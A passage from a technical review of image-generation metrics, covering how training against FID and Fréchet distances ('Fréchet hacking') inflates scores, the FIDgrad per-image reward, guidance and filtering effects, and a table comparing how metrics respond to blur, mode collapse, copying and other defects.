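Training on SigLIP features more than doubled the FID and more than halved the ratio. From their own look at the samples, Yang and colleagues judged that the models trained on newer encoders produced objects with better structure than the model with the lowest FID. Their human study did not include the Inception-only models.

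A generator's FID is a poor guide to its results with the other encoders. Three generators reached the record FID of 0.72, with six-encoder ratios of 4.86, 6.01 and 10.18. Training the third, JiT-H, on FID lowered its FID from 1.97 to 0.72 but raised its ratio from 7.66 to 10.18, so it moved further from real photographs on the average of the six encoders.

Generators that never trained on FID also change places when the encoders change:

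| Generator | FID | Six-encoder ratio | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-L (pixel version) | 1.43 | 10.51 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| PixNerd-XL | 2.10 | 5.01 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 3.26 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 6.87 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| pMF-H after FD-loss with three encoders | 0.77 | 1.89 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Every generator has a six-encoder ratio above 1, so all of them score worse than real photographs. The best model averages 1.89, but its ratios for individual encoders range from 0.35 on MAE features to 5.77 on CLIP features. Its training used three encoders, including MAE but not CLIP. The 0.35 lowers the average even though it doesn't mean that the images are more realistic than photographs. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the ratio as a replacement for human evaluation.

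They also tested how far they could push the older metrics. A generator trained at 100 times the usual learning rate reached an Inception Score of 660 and an FID of 2.09, but its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and its six-encoder ratio was 50.66.

### The vote against real photographs

A broader metric might be harder to exploit without being a better measure of quality, so Yang and colleagues ran a human preference study. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes. For each vote, a person compared two grids of nine random images from the same category and either chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. Ties counted as half a win for each side.

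In the first part, people compared images from three generators before and after FD-loss training with three encoders, using the same noise for both versions. They preferred the trained version of each generator. In the second part, people compared generated images with real validation photographs. The trained pMF-H did best among the generators, but people still preferred the photographs.

The votes therefore agree with the six-encoder ratio and contradict FID, which puts that generator well ahead of the photographs. But the study is small, with only 17 voters and about 490 votes for each of the six pairings if the votes were divided evenly. It also asked which grid looked better, not which one was real.

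### Fréchet hacking

*AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for training that keeps improving the chosen distance while the images, or the distances computed with other encoders, stay the same or get worse. The paper demonstrates this in two ways.

In the first, they froze a generator and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every output. The pattern was plainly visible and made the pictures look worse, but FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. Chen's noise images had already shown that unrecognisable pictures can get a good FID, but Chen's program adjusted the images to fit a particular reference sample, whereas here one fixed pattern was enough to improve the score.

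In the second experiment, a generator was trained further on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the ratio on Inception features improved by 29.4%, while the ratio on CLIP features, which were not used in training, worsened by 8.5%.

To measure the problem, Gao and colleagues average the ratio over only the three encoders that the training doesn't use (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP). For JiT-B, the smallest version of JiT, the gains shrink as the measure moves away from the training target:

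| JiT-B | FID | Six-encoder ratio | Ratio on the three unused encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, many steps | 3.71 | 15.65 | 15.06 |
| After FD-loss, one step | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| Improvement | 73% | 65% | 44% |

FD-loss still achieves a substantial 44% improvement on encoders not used in training, so it does more than exploit the metric, though its benefit is smaller than the headline improvement.

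Their remedy is to add an encoder that trains alongside the generator. As in a GAN, the encoder learns to increase the Fréchet distance between real and generated images, while the generator learns to reduce it. The encoder could increase the distance trivially by multiplying all its features by a constant $c$, which multiplies the distance by $c^2$, so they rescale the features to give real images a standard spread. Without this rescaling, FID rose to 10.69.

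With it, JiT-B's ratio on the three unused encoders fell from 8.45 to 6.03. The largest pMF model reached a six-encoder ratio of 1.74, compared with 1.89 with FD-loss alone. Its ratio on the three unused encoders was 2.50. Gao and colleagues also report the score on those three encoders when they compare design choices, so some of the advantage may come from choosing designs that suit these encoders, even though they were not used in training.

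### FID as a reward for one image

FID describes a set of images, so it can't directly tell a training program whether one picture is good. Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, convert it into a score for one image by asking how FID would change if that image became slightly more common in the output. They call the reward FIDgrad. For a single feature, with $\mu$ for the mean and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images, their formula becomes

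$$r(z)=-2(\mu_g-\mu_r)\,u-\Big(1-\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_g}\Big)(u^2-\sigma_g^2),\qquad u=z-\mu_g$$

where $z$ is the image's feature value. The first part is positive for an image that moves the generated average towards the real one. The second is positive for an image that corrects the spread.

A high reward doesn't mean that an image is realistic. If the real values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, an image at 1.5 gets a reward of −0.91 because it pulls the generated average further from the real one. An image at −0.5 gets 1.09. An image at −10, which is ten standard deviations from the real average and almost certainly broken, gets 37.9, because the generated set is too narrow and its average is too high, and an extreme low value helps to correct both.

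Erbach and colleagues limit the damage in two ways. They use the reward only to train a small network that chooses the order in which a frozen generator, MAR-B, fills in the parts of an image. The network can't make the generator draw anything new. They also compare only eight versions of an image at a time, all from the same noise and category, and standardise the rewards within each group, so no version can score more than about 2.6.

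The last column of the table gives the average ratio over five encoders, leaving out Inception-v3 because the reward uses it. Some runs also erased 32 patches during generation and regenerated them.

| Order of patches | Patches redrawn | FID | Inception Score | Ratio on five other encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 4.09 | 181 | 13.69 |
| Random | 32 | 3.80 | 186 | 12.82 |
| Learned from FIDgrad | 0 | 2.78 | 207 | 13.28 |
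| Learned from FIDgrad | 32 | 2.70 | 213 | 12.47 |

The learned order improved FID by 32% but the ratio on the other encoders by only 3%. Redrawing 32 patches at random, without any learning, improved that ratio by 6%. Every measure improved, which Erbach and colleagues cite as evidence that the gains are not solely due to over-optimising the reward. However, most of the gain in FID did not carry over to the other encoders.

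### Guidance

Most ImageNet scores also depend on guidance, which the researcher can set after training. The usual form runs the model twice, once with the category label and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$x=x_{\text{without}}+w\,(x_{\text{with}}-x_{\text{without}})$$

If a pixel has brightness 100 without the label and 110 with it, a guidance strength $w$ of 1 gives 110 and a strength of 1.5 gives 115. The outputs become more typical of their category and less varied. The published scores of DiT-XL/2 show the effect on the panel:

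| Images | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2, no guidance | 9.6 | 122 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DiT-XL/2, strength 1.5 | 2.27 | 278 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 232 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Guidance raises the Inception Score and precision from below the value for real images to above it. Recall starts at about the value for real images and falls well below it. At moderate guidance strength, FID improves because the gain in recognisable images outweighs the loss of variety, but with more guidance it gets worse again.

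The metrics reach their best values at different guidance strengths. In one of Yue and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, guidance raised the Inception Score from 190 to 247 but slightly worsened FID, from 10.12 to 10.47. People in the study by Stein and colleagues found strongly guided images harder to tell from photographs, although the images were much less varied. Researchers can therefore choose the strength that suits their metric, and they usually choose the one with the best FID. Yang and colleagues used the best-FID settings for the generators in their human study, so their voters may not have seen the most convincing images the generators could make.

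An unconditional generator has no label to leave out, so it can't use this form of guidance. Balmaseda and colleagues guide their unconditional model with a different signal, and the truncation trick makes a similar trade-off between image quality and variety in GANs.

Discarding bad outputs also changes the scores. Vashist and Li pass each generated ImageNet picture through an autoencoder and reject it if the reconstruction differs too much from the original, which removes about 5% of the pictures. FID improved from 4.16 to 2.56, while precision rose from 0.77 to 0.79 and recall from 0.49 to 0.50. A fair comparison applies the same filter to every model or uses no filter.

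### Where the kinds of evidence agree and clash

The next table shows how each kind of measure responds to five defects. Each cell gives the defect's reported or derived effect on the score, and a blank means none of the studies discussed so far tested that combination. "Paired metric" means squared error against randomly chosen real photographs, except in the last row.

| Defect | Paired metric | FID | Precision and recall | People judging real or fake | Classifier-based scores |
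|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Improves; the average image has half a perfect generator's error | Barely changes with mild blur | | | TRIG's single-image score fell from 0.967 to 0.462 in one example |
| Mode collapse | Improves as variety falls | Worsens; it detected the loss of two of ten categories 93% of the time | Recall fell from 0.75 to as little as 0.025 with strong guidance | Error rate rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with strong guidance | Inception Score can stay at its maximum; accuracy on real photographs fell to 5.1% after training on low-variety images |
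| Copying | Same as for a perfect generator | Improved as copies replaced other brain scans | Both stay high if the copies are varied | Error rate approaches 50% | Inception Score stays high; training on copies works as well as training on real images |
| Odd texture | Static with the right variance ties with a perfect generator | Improved from 3.31 to 2.56 with visible noise | Both stayed at 1.00 for visibly noisy copies of the reference photographs | Accuracy on StyleGAN3 faces rose from 65% to 79% after a lesson on its faults | TRIG's ranking correlated at −0.75 with people's choices (−1 is ideal) |
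| Wrong anatomy | Little change in an adapted LPIPS | Little change when tumour edges blur | Little change when tumour edges blur | | Predicted quality of tumour outlines fell from 0.948 to 0.845 |

The measures disagree most clearly about mode collapse. Strong guidance sharply lowers recall, but people mistake the generated images for real ones more often, so a paper that reports only one of these results would give the wrong impression. When images have odd texture, FID and human judgement can move in opposite directions.

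None of the scores in the copying row gets worse when a generator copies training images. The only way to check for copying itself is to search the training set directly, as Stein and colleagues did with a calibrated pixel distance.

Some cells have weaker evidence than others. The precision and recall test used noisy copies of images that were in the reference set, and the "little change" entries for anatomy depend on a heat map that could hide moderate changes.
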